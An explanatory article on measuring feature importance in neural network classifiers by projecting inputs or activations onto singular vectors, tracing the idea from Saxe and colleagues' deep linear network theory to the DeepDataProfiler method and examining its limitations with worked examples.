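# Using projections onto singular vectors to measure how important a feature is for a classification decision

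## What is a projection onto a singular vector?

The singular vectors of a matrix are perpendicular directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix stretches them. The projection of an input onto one of them is a number that measures how much of the input lies along that direction. A trained classifier, such as a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, consists largely of matrices, so anyone with access to its internals can compute these projections for any photograph. Some researchers use them to measure importance. If the stripes in a picture produce a large projection, they conclude that the stripes mattered for the decision.

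### The classifier

A neural network classifier works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. An image enters as a vector of pixel values and passes through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix of weights W, so that each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, and adds a constant vector, the bias. It then applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. The most common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinear function, the layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because multiplying by two matrices in turn is the same as multiplying by their product.

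Image classifiers often contain convolutional layers, which apply the same small sets of weights, called filters, to every patch of the image. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (Praggastis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes these layers in the same way, by flattening each patch into a vector and each filter into a row of W.

A layer's activation is the vector it produces for one input. The last layer produces logits, one raw score per class, which a final function turns into probabilities. The classifier picks the class with the largest logit. Often only the comparison between two classes matters, and we can measure it with the margin, which is the logit of one class minus the logit of the other. If the logit is 7 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", the margin of cat over dog is 2. The classifier scores cat above dog as long as this margin is positive.

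A feature is a property of the input that a model may represent, such as stripes or a beak, but usage varies. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses the word for the properties that its network has to predict about an item, such as a canary's ability to fly.

### The singular value decomposition

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a product of three others, W = U S V^T, where the T marks a transpose (rows and columns swapped). The columns of V are the right singular vectors v_i, perpendicular directions of length one on the input side of the matrix. The columns of U are the left singular vectors u_i, perpendicular directions of length one on the output side. S holds the singular values s_i, which are never negative and run from largest to smallest. One equation ties the pieces together:

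W v_i = s_i u_i

The matrix takes the direction v_i, stretches it by s_i and turns it into the direction u_i. Every real matrix has such a decomposition.

*Singular Value Decomposition* (Agron, 2026) starts in the plane, where a matrix maps the unit circle to an ellipse. Most pairs of perpendicular input directions are no longer perpendicular after the mapping, but there is always a pair that stays perpendicular, and it lands on the axes of the ellipse. In any number of dimensions, v_1 is the input direction that the matrix stretches most, v_2 is the direction it stretches most among those perpendicular to v_1, and so on. The singular values are the amounts of stretching, so they are sorted from largest to smallest.

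Because the v_i are perpendicular and of length one, they serve as a set of axes for the input. The coordinate of an input x along v_i is the inner product v_i · x, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up. This is the projection. Multiplying by W then gives

W x = s_1 (v_1 · x) u_1 + s_2 (v_2 · x) u_2 + …

Each term contains the projection v_i · x, which measures how much of the input lies along v_i. Multiplying the projection by its singular value gives s_i (v_i · x), the amount the matrix passes on, which Praggastis and colleagues call the signal. Any importance score built from either quantity is a projection score.

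Take the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and (1, −1) to itself. So its singular values are 3 and 1, with v_1 = (1, 1)/√2 and v_2 = (1, −1)/√2. For the input x = (3, 1) the projections are

- v_1 · x = (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83
- v_2 · x = (3 − 1)/√2 ≈ 1.41

and the signals are 3 × 2.83 ≈ 8.49 and 1 × 1.41 ≈ 1.41. Laid along the output directions, the signals become (6, 6) and (1, −1), which add up to (7, 5). Direct multiplication of x by W gives the same result.

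In this example u_i equals v_i, which happens only for symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues. In general, u_i and v_i differ. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (−0.5, 1.5), Agron finds v_1 at an angle of 34.1 degrees and u_1 at 10.9 degrees.

Ranking directions by signal can give a different order than ranking them by projection. The input (3, −1) has projections of 1.41 and 2.83, so the second direction looks more important, but its signals are 4.24 and 2.83, so the first direction ranks higher. If a singular value is zero, the signal is zero however large the projection is. Projections and signals also grow with the length of x, so doubling every entry of x doubles them.

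The decomposition covers only the matrix, and in most layers ReLU comes next. Dittmer, King and Maass (2018), in *Singular Values for ReLU Layers*, write the combined step, leaving out the bias, as

ReLU(W x) = D_x U S V^T x

where D_x is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that deletes the negative outputs. The subscript is a reminder that the pattern of deletions depends on the input. In the example, x = (1, −1) has signals of 0 and 1.41, and W x is (1, −1). ReLU turns this into (1, 0), which has a component of 0.71 along u_1 and another 0.71 along u_2. Half of the second signal has gone, and something has appeared along the first output direction, where the signal was zero.

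### Flipped signs and tied values

A matrix does not fully determine its singular vectors. Reversing both v_i and u_i leaves the matrix unchanged because the two minus signs cancel. With v_1 and u_1 reversed, the input (3, 1) has a projection of −2.83 and a signal of −8.49, and multiplying the reversed u_1 by that signal still gives (6, 6). The sign of a projection score can therefore be interpreted only after the sign of the singular vector has been chosen.

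Software chooses the sign of a singular vector arbitrarily. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, ran two standard MATLAB routines on the same small matrix and got opposite signs for three of the four pairs of singular vectors. They also factored a table of alcohol consumption, life expectancy and heart disease in ten countries. Every entry in the table was positive, but every entry of the first right singular vector came out negative. They propose choosing the sign that makes a vector point the same way as most of the data it represents, giving large projections more weight. This rule gives no clear answer when the projections are close to zero or the data vectors point equally in all directions.

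The arbitrary sign of singular vectors also causes problems when comparing models. *ISO* (2026) compares the weights of several expert models with those of a base model, and warns that two singular vectors whose signs have not been aligned can be about two apart, the maximum for unit vectors, even when the underlying direction has barely changed. The fix is to flip the signs of each pair of left and right singular vectors, where necessary, to match the base model.

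Equal singular values allow more choices of singular vectors. The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) doubles every vector, so any pair of perpendicular unit vectors can serve as its singular vectors. The input (3, 1) has projections of 3 and 1 along the ordinary axes, 2.83 and 1.41 along the diagonals, and 3.16 and 0 if the first vector points straight at the input. Only the sum of their squares, 10, is the same each time. A score for one of these vectors therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of pair, but a score for the whole subspace they span does not.

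Praggastis and colleagues assume that no two nonzero singular values in their weight matrices are equal and note that this holds in practice. Nearly equal singular values also cause problems, because a small change to the matrix can greatly change the direction of its singular vectors. The matrix with rows (2.01, 0) and (0, 2) has singular values of 2.01 and 2, and its first singular vector lies along the horizontal axis. Changing each entry by 0.005, to give rows (2.005, 0.005) and (0.005, 2.005), leaves the singular values the same but rotates the first singular vector by 45 degrees.

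### Principal component analysis

Many readers will know the SVD from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of data points varies most. If each row of a matrix A is a data point, and A is centred by subtracting the average of each column, then the right singular vectors of A are the principal components. The variance of the data along v_i is s_i²/(n − 1), where n is the number of points, as Agron shows. Some accounts, including *σ-PCA* (2023), divide by n instead, which doesn't change the directions.

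For example, the points (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have an average of zero, so they are already centred. The matrix with these points as rows has singular values 4 and 2, and its right singular vectors are the same two diagonals as before. The projections of the points onto v_1 are 2.83, −2.83, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 16, which is s_1². The variance is 16/3, or about 5.3, along v_1 and about 1.3 along v_2.

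The singular value s_i plays different roles in a weight matrix and a data matrix. In a weight matrix, it is a multiplier that the layer applies to any input, so multiplying a projection by s_i gives an actual part of the layer's output. In a data matrix, s_i summarizes the projections of the points already collected, and a different collection would give a different value. Multiplying a projection by s_i here only gives extra weight to directions in which the sample happens to be spread out.

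### Which matrix supplies the vectors

Researchers take singular vectors from several different matrices, and "a large singular value" means something different for each.

| Matrix | A large singular value means |
|---|---|
| Correlations between inputs and correct outputs in the training data | A pattern of inputs and a pattern of outputs go together strongly in the data |
| The weights of a layer | The layer amplifies inputs along that direction |
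| Activations of a layer over many inputs, centred | The activations differ widely along that direction from one input to another |
| Activations at the various positions in one image | Much of the layer's response to this image lies along that direction |
| Derivatives of the outputs with respect to an activation | A small step along that direction changes the outputs a great deal |

The correlation matrix is computed from the training data alone, without a trained network. Saxe and colleagues multiply each correct output vector by its input vector, which gives a grid of products, and average these grids over the training set. In their example, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the outputs are properties such as moving, flying or having petals. One singular vector separates the animals from the plants. It has a larger singular value than the vector that separates bird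 from fish, because the animal–plant distinction accounts for more of the data. These singular vectors describe a network only to the extent that training has reproduced them in its weights. Saxe and colleagues prove that training does this in a simplified network without ReLU.

Activations depend on both the network and the choice of images. *TorchPRISM* (2021), a tool for visualising image classifiers, reshapes the last convolutional layer's activations for a batch of images into one matrix, centres it and keeps the three strongest components. An image's projections can therefore change with the rest of the batch. *Eigen-CAM* (2020) factors the activations for a single image and projects them onto the first singular vector to produce a heat map, which doesn't depend on any other image. The *Eigen-CAM* paper calls the columns of V left singular vectors, but they are usually called right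 singular vectors.

Of the entries in the table, only derivatives directly measure how the output responds to a change. Grad-CAM, a widely used family of heat-map methods, uses the derivatives of one class's score with respect to the activations. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) explains that the sign of each derivative indicates whether the score rises or falls as the activation at that point increases. One class supplies only a single row of derivatives, and the SVD of a single row adds no information, because its one nonzero singular value is the row's length and the matching singular vector is the row's direction. With a row for each class, the SVD ranks directions by their joint effect on all the logits.

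Unlike the weights, the derivatives can change from input to input. For the small layer above, followed by ReLU, the matrix of derivatives at x = (3, 1) is W itself, since both outputs are positive. At x = (1, −1), ReLU sets the second output to zero, and the derivatives of the two outputs become (2, 1) and (0, 0). This matrix has one nonzero singular value, √5 (about 2.24), and the corresponding singular vector points along (2, 1), unlike either singular vector of W.

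## How did singular vectors become a measure of feature importance?

The practice traces back to a theory of how people learn categories. Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animal against plant, before narrow ones, such as bird against fish. To explain why, Saxe and colleagues analysed a small network that learns facts about living things, and showed that the singular vectors of its training data determine what it learns and in what order. They released a preprint in 2018 and published the work in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2019. In 2022, Praggastis and colleagues cited it as a precedent for measuring the importance of features by projection. The theory contains a projection and a measure of importance, but they are separate quantities, and neither concerns the inputs a classifier relies on.

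### A network that predicts properties

The network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as flying. The input x identifies the item, and the output has one number per property. A matrix W1 turns the input into a hidden activation, and a matrix W2 turns that activation into the prediction, so the whole network computes W2 W1 x. It is called a "deep linear network" because it has no ReLU or other nonlinear function. The hidden layer therefore affects only how the network learns, not which predictions it can make.

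Each training step adjusts both matrices in the direction that most reduces the squared error of the prediction. When the steps are small, learning depends on two tables of averages: the correlations between inputs and outputs, and the correlations among the inputs. Saxe and colleagues factor the input–output correlations with the SVD and call each singular value, together with its two singular vectors, a mode. If each item has its own input number, v_i has one entry per item, giving the item's position along some distinction, and u_i has one entry per property, showing which end of the distinction the property goes with.

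During training the network's overall map keeps these singular vectors, and only the strengths of the modes change:

W2(t) W1(t) = a_1(t) u_1 v_1^T + a_2(t) u_2 v_2^T + …

The strength of a mode grows at the rate (2/τ) a_i (s_i − a_i), where t counts passes through the training data and τ is a time constant, larger when the training steps are smaller. Growth is slow at first because a_i is small, and slow at the end because little remains to be learned. Solving for a_i gives an S-shaped curve that levels off at s_i:

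a_i(t) = s_i e^(2 s_i t/τ) / (e^(2 s_i t/τ) − 1 + s_i/a_i(0))

A mode that starts at a tiny strength ε comes within ε of its final strength s_i after a time of about (τ/s_i) ln(s_i/ε), so the network learns modes with large singular values first. Without a hidden layer, this ordering almost disappears. If the modes start from zero, each one's strength follows the curve s_i (1 − e^(−t/τ)), so they all reach any given fraction of their final strength at the same time.

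### Canary, salmon, oak and rose

The standard example has four items and seven properties.

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In their simulation Saxe and colleagues multiply this table by 2.8, which rescales the singular values and leaves the singular vectors alone. Factoring the table directly gives four modes:

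| Mode | Singular value | Entries for canary, salmon, oak, rose | Largest property entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Grow 0.756 |
| Animal–plant | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | Move 0.577, roots −0.577 |
| Bird–fish | 1 | 0.707, −0.707, 0, 0 | Fly 0.707, swim −0.707 |
| Tree–flower | 1 | 0, 0, 0.707, −0.707 | Bark 0.707, petals −0.707 |

On the animal–plant mode, "fly" has an entry of 0.289, half that of "move", because only one of the two animals flies.

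The network's prediction for one property of one item is a sum over modes. After training, each mode contributes its singular value times the property's entry times the item's entry, or s_i u_i(property) v_i(item). For the prediction that a canary can fly, the contributions are

- uniform: 2.65 × 0.189 × 0.5 = 1/4
- animal–plant: 1.73 × 0.289 × 0.5 = 1/4
- bird–fish: 1 × 0.707 × 0.707 = 1/2
- tree–flower: 0

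These add up to 1, the correct answer. The bird–fish mode contributes most, even though no mode has a smaller singular value. A singular value measures how much of the whole table a mode accounts for, so it is a poor measure of how much the mode contributes to any one cell.

Contributions can also be negative. For the prediction that a salmon can fly, they are 1/4, 1/4 and −1/2, which sum to zero. But the network learns the modes at different times, so its prediction is temporarily wrong. With τ = 1 and starting strengths of 0.0001, the first two modes reach half their final strength at times 1.9 and 2.8, and the bird–fish mode only at 4.6. The prediction that salmon can fly climbs to about 0.43 before falling back to zero. Saxe and colleagues call this an illusory correlation and compare it to children's belief that worms have bones. A network without a hidden layer never makes this kind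 of error.

The bird–fish mode's contribution of 1/2 depends on the choice of singular vectors. The last two modes have the same singular value, so other pairs of vectors can take their place. One such pair has the item entries (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5). "Fly" then has an entry of 0.5 in each of the matching left singular vectors, and each mode contributes 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/4. With this pair, all four modes contribute equally to "canary can fly", even though the first of the new vectors groups the canary with the oak and the salmon with the rose. Only the sum of the two tied modes' contributions, 1/2, is the same for both pairs.

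Ties like this arise whenever the data have a regular tree structure. In the supplement to the preprint, Saxe and colleagues show that the singular value of a distinction in such a tree depends only on its level. In a tree of eight items with two branches at every fork, the second level has two tied distinctions and the third has four. The singular vectors that match recognisable categories are one choice among many, and the learning curves give no reason to prefer them, since tied modes with equal starting strengths grow at the same rate.

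### Typicality and prototypes

Psychologists have long known that people treat category membership as a matter of degree. For example, most people consider a sparrow a more typical bird than a penguin. Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality for a distinction as its entry in v_i, the singular vector for that distinction. On a bird–fish axis, typical birds have large positive entries and typical fish have large negative ones. More typical items produce a larger response along the corresponding mode, so they do better on any task where a larger response helps.

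Typicality is also a projection. Write o for the item's list of properties, that is, its column in the table. Then

v_i(item) = (u_i · o) / s_i

Saxe and colleagues' formula has an extra factor for the number of training examples, because they decompose averages rather than the table itself. The canary's projection onto the animal–plant mode is the sum of the entries for "grow", "move" and "fly", 0 + 0.577 + 0.289 = 0.866, and dividing by 1.73 gives 0.5. A snail, which isn't in the table, grows and moves but has none of the four unique properties. The same formula gives 0.577/1.73 = 0.33, so the snail counts as a less typical animal than the canary.

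Earlier accounts of typicality also added up an item's properties with weights, but researchers often chose the weights by judgement, using what they already knew about the categories. Here the SVD supplies the weights. They come from a matching formula that runs the other way, in which r is a property's row in the table:

u_i(property) = (v_i · r) / s_i

So u_i is an average of all the items' property lists, weighted by each item's typicality, and Saxe and colleagues call it the category prototype. For "move" the formula gives (0.5 + 0.5)/1.73 = 0.577, and for "fly" 0.5/1.73 = 0.289. For "grow" the animals and plants cancel, giving zero. Saxe and colleagues write that each entry signifies "how important feature m is in distinction α", where α numbers the modes. This is the theory's measure of importance, and it is high for properties that separate the two sides of a distinction and zero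 for properties that both sides share equally.

The published version restricts the results on typicality and prototypes to data from binary trees, in which each singular vector corresponds to one distinction between categories. When categories cut across each other, as male and female cut across animal species, singular vectors can span several branches of the hierarchy. Even within a binary tree, the ties described above mean that someone has to pick the vectors that match the categories.

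### What the theory assumes

By 2026 the order of learning had become a standard result. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists deep linear networks among the simplified models whose training researchers can solve exactly. It gives two conditions, that the starting weights are aligned with the task and that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The network must also be linear. Later work has tested or relaxed all three conditions.

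A linear network converges to the best linear fit to its training data. In the *Supplementary Information* to their published paper, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli consider only cases where a linear map can reproduce the true associations between items and properties. They also concede that their model captures only a small part of human knowledge about categories and leaves out anything that depends on context. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the approach to ReLU networks by calculating how linear networks, and modules made from them, learn. This helps explain how ReLU networks learn, but a ReLU network as a whole has no single matrix to factor, so it lacks the single fixed set of singular vectors that makes the canary example simple.

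The learning curve holds exactly only if each mode starts with equal strength in both layers (balanced) and the modes don't influence one another (decoupled). *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) calls the balance condition quite specific and points out that random Gaussian weights, a common starting point, don't satisfy it. Saxe and colleagues instead use small random weights, which approximately meet both conditions, and their simulations follow the predicted curves. Their solution doesn't cover networks that already have substantial knowledge when training starts, such as a classifier fine-tuned from an earlier model. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) describes a set of starting weights for which training changes only the singular values of each layer and leaves the singular vectors fixed.

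Starting weights can affect a network's individual layers even when the final predictions are the same, because many pairs of matrices W1 and W2 have the same product. If training starts from small weights, the right singular vectors of W1 end up close to the v_i, with singular values close to √a_i. If it starts from large weights, W1 can have quite different singular vectors even though the product is correct. Saxe and colleagues trained two networks from large random weights and found that both learned the same overall map but represented the similarities between items differently in their hidden layers. We therefore can't infer from a trained network's good predictions alone that the singular vectors of a single layer are close to the v_i.

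In the example, each item has its own input number, so the inputs are uncorrelated and a canary looks no more like a salmon than like an oak. Real inputs, such as photographs, are strongly correlated. The supplement covers the case where the inputs vary by different amounts along the singular vectors v_i but are otherwise uncorrelated. If λ_i is the variance along v_i, the mode's strength levels off at s_i/λ_i instead of s_i, which can change the order of importance. Suppose one mode has a singular value of 4 and an input variance of 4, and another has a singular value of 3 and an input variance of 1. The first is stronger in the data, but in the trained network its strength is 1 and the other's is 3.

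In general, the input correlations don't line up with the v_i. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) studies a linear network with a single output, y = β · x, which depends only on the direction β. The inputs have variance 1 in every direction except μ, where the variance is much larger. Learning now has two phases. The network's weights first grow along the input–output correlation, then turn sharply towards β.

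The two directions can differ greatly. In one simulation, the variance along μ is 21 and the inner product of μ and β is 0.3. The input–output correlation is then β + 6μ, which lies about 64 degrees from β and only 9 degrees from μ. With one output, there is only one singular vector, and it points mostly along μ because the inputs vary so much in that direction. A score based on it would rate an input by how far it lies along μ, while the trained network responds only to β.

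Other work applies the theory under nearly the same conditions. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) trains a chain of networks, each for a short time, using each network's outputs as the training targets for the next. The singular vectors stay the same down the chain and only the strengths change. Without a hidden layer, every mode weakens in each generation until nothing learned remains. With a hidden layer, easily learned modes can survive while others fade. A large singular value therefore predicts which patterns in the data will survive down the chain, but it doesn't explain why a network makes a particular decision.

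### The step to individual classifications

Praggastis and colleagues write that the work of Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli is notable for using projection onto singular vectors as "a measure of the importance of a feature for an individual classification". They also cite Martin and Mahoney, who relate the singular values of a network's weights to the quality of its training. From this work, Praggastis and colleagues conclude that singular vectors may be key to understanding what a model represents. They then project the activations of image classifiers onto singular vectors of the layers' weights.

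The description runs several quantities together.

| Quantity | Changes with the item | Changes with the property |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality, v_i(item) | Yes | No |
| Prototype entry, u_i(property) | No | Yes |
| Contribution, s_i u_i(property) v_i(item) | Yes | Yes |

Typicality is the projection. With one input number per item, it equals v_i · x, the projection of the input as defined for any matrix. But it is a score for a whole item, and it has the same value whichever property the network is predicting. The prototype entry is the measure of importance, but it is the same for every item because it describes a distinction in the training data. The contribution comes closest to the description because it concerns an individual prediction. However, it measures how much one mode adds to the prediction of one property, and that property is an output. The network has to predict "fly" for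 a canary and never uses it as evidence that the animal is a canary.

The supplement places the theory even further from image classification. It suggests that the input could be the output of a conventional image-recognition network, in which case the theory would cover only what happens after recognition.

Reversing the network, so that it receives the properties and picks the item, turns the same table into a real classifier. The properties are now the input features, the four items are classes with one logit each, and the property vectors u_i are on the input side. The inputs are correlated, since everything that flies also moves, but the correlations line up with the u_i, so the rule for unequal variances applies. The variance along u_i is proportional to s_i², and the trained strengths are 1/s_i: 0.378 for the uniform mode, 0.577 for animal–plant, and 1 for the other two. The two modes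 with the largest singular values in the data therefore have the smallest ones in the classifier.

When this classifier receives the canary's properties, the projections onto the uniform, animal–plant and bird–fish directions are 1.32, 0.87 and 0.71, and the corresponding signals are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71. The logits for "canary" and "salmon" are 1 and 0. The uniform and animal–plant modes add the same amount to both logits, so the margin of 1 comes entirely from the bird–fish mode, which has the smallest projection. In terms of the inputs, the margin equals the value of "fly" minus the value of "swim". Deleting "move" from the input therefore leaves the margin unchanged, even though the canary moves and "move" has the largest entry in the animal–plant prototype.

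## How is the score computed from a classifier's weights?

The main method that takes singular vectors from a classifier's weights comes from Praggastis and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They compute the singular vectors of each layer's weights, measure an image's signal along each vector, and record which vectors respond strongly to which classes. Their Python library, DeepDataProfiler, does the calculations. The vectors depend only on the weights, so they are the same for every image.

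### From filters to a matrix

A convolutional layer stores its weights in a four-dimensional array, or tensor. The layer has d filters, each covering k × k positions in c channels (a colour photograph has three channels, and deeper layers have hundreds). Flattening each filter into a row turns the tensor into a matrix W with d rows and ck² columns. Each flattened patch of the input also has length ck².

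If the input is m × m positions and the filter moves one position at a time, there are n² patches, where n = m − k + 1. Placing the patches side by side as the columns of a matrix P gives the output of the whole layer, before the bias:

W P = U S V^T P

Row i of S V^T P holds the signal s_i (v_i · x) for every patch x. Arranging these signals in an n × n grid gives a heat map of where in the image the direction v_i is strong.

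Praggastis and colleagues illustrate the steps on a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. The network's first layer has 32 single-channel filters of 3 × 3 pixels, and each image contains 26 × 26 = 676 patches of that size. W is a 32 × 9 matrix with at most nine nonzero singular values, so the layer's 32 output channels are combinations of at most nine signal maps.

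The signal can also be computed from the output side, because u_i · (W x) = s_i (v_i · x). This is why two descriptions of the method are worded differently. The paper projects patches onto right singular vectors, while the project's final report, *DeepDataProfiler* (Praggastis, Brown and colleagues, 2022), projects activations onto left singular vectors. The two calculations agree if the activations are taken before the bias and ReLU, but generally differ if they are taken afterward.

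In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input. The layer's weights already form a matrix, so they need no unfolding, and the whole input is treated as a single patch.

### The larger alternative

There is another way to write a convolution as a matrix. The Toeplitz matrix acts on the whole image at once, with a separate row for every filter at every position. For a filter with weights (a, b) and a row of four pixels, it is

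- (a, b, 0, 0)
- (0, a, b, 0)
- (0, 0, a, b)

whereas the unfolded matrix is the single row (a, b). In general the Toeplitz matrix has dn² rows and cm² columns, and its singular vectors are patterns across the whole image.

Praggastis and colleagues prefer the unfolded matrix because a convolutional layer applies the same weights to each patch separately. The Toeplitz matrix also compares each filter with shifted copies of itself and of the other filters, and they find the meaning of those comparisons unclear.

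However, the unfolded matrix doesn't account for the overlap between patches. The filter (1, 1) has an unfolded singular value of √2, so it can multiply the norm of a single patch by at most about 1.41. On a long row of ones, every output is 2, so the layer nearly doubles the norm of the whole input. A singular value of the unfolded matrix therefore describes the layer's effect on a patch and can understate its effect on an image.

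Praggastis and colleagues support their choice with work by Martin and Mahoney on the spectra of trained networks, where a spectrum is the distribution of the squared singular values. In well-trained fully connected layers, this distribution tends to be heavy-tailed, with a few values far larger than the rest. Martin and Mahoney fit a power law to the tail, in which the number of values near λ is proportional to λ^(−α). A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail, which they associate with better training.

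For the first layer of VGG-16, a widely used image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, the unfolded matrix has a heavy tail and the Toeplitz matrix does not. The later layers give a mixed picture:

| Layer of VGG-16 | Singular values, unfolded | Singular values, Toeplitz | α, unfolded | α, Toeplitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 3.21 million | 1.66 | 4.63 |
| 4 | 128 | 6.42 million | 1.87 | 4.48 |
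| 6 | 256 | 3.21 million | 2.07 | 3.42 |
| 7 | 256 | 3.21 million | 4.42 | 2.92 |
| 10 | 512 | 1.61 million | 3.03 | 2.28 |
| 13 | 512 | 1.61 million | 4.02 | 1.75 |

The unfolded matrix has the smaller exponent in layers 2 to 6, and the Toeplitz matrix has the smaller one in layers 7 to 13. If a heavier tail (a smaller exponent) were the only criterion, the Toeplitz matrix would be the better choice in seven of these twelve layers.

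A second comparison favours the unfolded matrix more clearly. Martin and Mahoney combine the exponents of all layers into one number for the network,

α̂ = α_1 log λ_1 + α_2 log λ_2 + …

where λ_l is the largest squared singular value in layer l. A smaller α̂ should go with higher test accuracy. Praggastis and colleagues computed α̂ for networks from three families, ResNeXt, FD-MobileNet and MeNet, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The unfolded matrix predicted accuracy considerably better than the Toeplitz matrix, and also better than the matrices used in the earlier work. This is good evidence that the unfolded spectrum reflects the quality of a network's training. It concerns whole networks, though, and the step from there to individual singular vectors is, in their own word, an "intuition".

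### From signals to classes

For each singular vector, an image has one signal per patch. Praggastis and colleagues average these signals over all patches. They count a vector as significant for an image if its average signal exceeds a threshold q, and as significant for a class if it is significant for at least p per cent of the images in that class. They require p to be above 50 and mostly use 75. At 75, a vector must exceed q in at least 38 images if the class has 50.

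Each layer has its own threshold q, set to a high quantile of all the layer's signals in a sample of images. If q is the 85% quantile, for example, 85% of the signals fall below it and about 15% always pass, however weak they are in absolute terms. Because all the vectors in a layer share one threshold, a vector with a small singular value needs a large projection to reach it.

The results go into a hypergraph, a graph whose edges can join any number of points. Each singular vector is a point, and each class is an edge that joins all the vectors significant for it. Vectors that are significant for exactly the same classes form a group. A group ranks above another if its classes include all of the other group's classes and at least one more. Suppose v_1 is significant for cats, dogs and trucks, v_2 and v_3 for cats and dogs, and v_4 for trucks. Then v_2 and v_3 form one group, v_4 forms another,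 and v_1 forms a third that ranks above both. Praggastis and colleagues call this ordering a semantic hierarchy and interpret the higher groups as more general concepts.

The hierarchy depends on the cut-offs. If v_2 also meets the cut-off for trucks when q is slightly lower, it leaves its group and joins v_1 at the top. Praggastis and colleagues vary q and p to produce a family of hypergraphs for the same layer.

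The paper uses two kinds of images to find out what a vector responds to. One is an artificial image, adjusted step by step to maximize the total signal along the vector. The other is a set of real images with the largest signals. According to the paper, the artificial images can spread a signal across the whole picture even when it is concentrated in one place in real images.

### Digits, photographs and uranium

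Praggastis and colleagues tried the method on two networks with these settings:

| Network and data | Layer | Quantile for q | Share of class, p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | Second convolutional | 85% | 75% |
| Small network, MNIST | First fully connected | 95% | 75% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Seventh convolutional | 90% | Over 50% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Eleventh convolutional | 50% | Two dog images only |

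Praggastis and colleagues used 50 test images of each digit for the MNIST network. The hypergraph for the second convolutional layer contains ten singular vectors in four groups. The top group is significant for all ten digits. Two of the other groups respond differently to the background. One has a vector that responds to large black areas and a second vector that responds most where black lies just left of a white stroke. The other has a single vector, which responds to patches with more white and narrow black edges. Praggastis and colleagues conclude that this part of the hierarchy separates digits partly by how much of the image is background. Two of these three vectors have singular values below 1 (0.90 and 0.88), so the layer shrinks inputs along directions that the method marks as significant.

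In the first fully connected layer, the artificial images for the two largest singular values contain recognisable shapes, including an S-curve and a figure eight.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the artificial images for VGG-16 had softer edges for singular vectors associated with living things than for those associated with vehicles. On ImageNet, Praggastis and colleagues looked for singular vectors shared by two photographs of dogs. For one shared vector, they mapped the regions of each photograph whose activations most resembled those of the vector's artificial image.

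Brown, a co-author of the paper, later wrote online that the singular vector with the largest singular value was consistently harder to interpret than the others. In several layers of VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, it tended to respond to something like fur or hair, which many classes share. So the method gives its largest multiplier to a direction that may not help much in distinguishing those classes.

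The project report also describes a use in nuclear forensics, where analysts try to work out how a nuclear material was made. The classifier was a ResNet-34, another standard image network, which sorted electron-microscope images of uranium compounds by the process that produced them. In one layer, singular vector 16 identified one process for making uranium dioxide. Positive signals along this vector corresponded to empty space between the particles, which forensics researchers had already suspected might matter. Praggastis and colleagues point out that real-world samples will probably be more dispersed, in which case the cue would fail. They also report that this classifier used large-scale shapes, while one built on a network trained to compress and reconstruct images relied heavily on texture.

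A finding like the one about empty space is useful as a hypothesis because it suggests images the classifier might get wrong. But the paper's evidence consists of pictures and associations between vectors and classes. Praggastis and colleagues include no ablation, so they don't measure whether removing the component along a significant vector changes a prediction.

PNNL's *Overview* of the software calls the singular directions "SVD neurons" and lists support for VGG-like and ResNet networks. More recent work, such as *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026), takes the SVD of transformer weights instead.

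### Averaging over patches

Averaging can hide strong responses. If half the patches in an image have a signal of +5 and the other half have −5, the average is zero, the same as for an image that produces no response. An image with a signal of 0.1 in every patch scores higher than both.

The cause is that the average signal is simply the signal of the average patch:

average of s_i (v_i · x) = s_i (v_i · x̄)

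where x̄ is the average of all the patches. Any difference between one patch and another disappears before the projection.

Suppose a layer has two filters, each two pixels wide, with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2). The unfolded matrix is the one from the first example, with singular values 3 and 1 and singular vectors along the diagonals. Sliding the filters along the pixels 1, 3, 1 gives the patches (1, 3) and (3, 1). Both signals along v_1 are 8.49, and so is their average. The signals along v_2 are −1.41 and 1.41, so their average is zero. The vector v_2 measures the difference between neighbouring pixels, and in a longer row these differences add up to the first pixel minus the last, divided by √2. The average along v_2 is therefore zero for any row that begins and ends at the same brightness, whether it is blank or has many edges.

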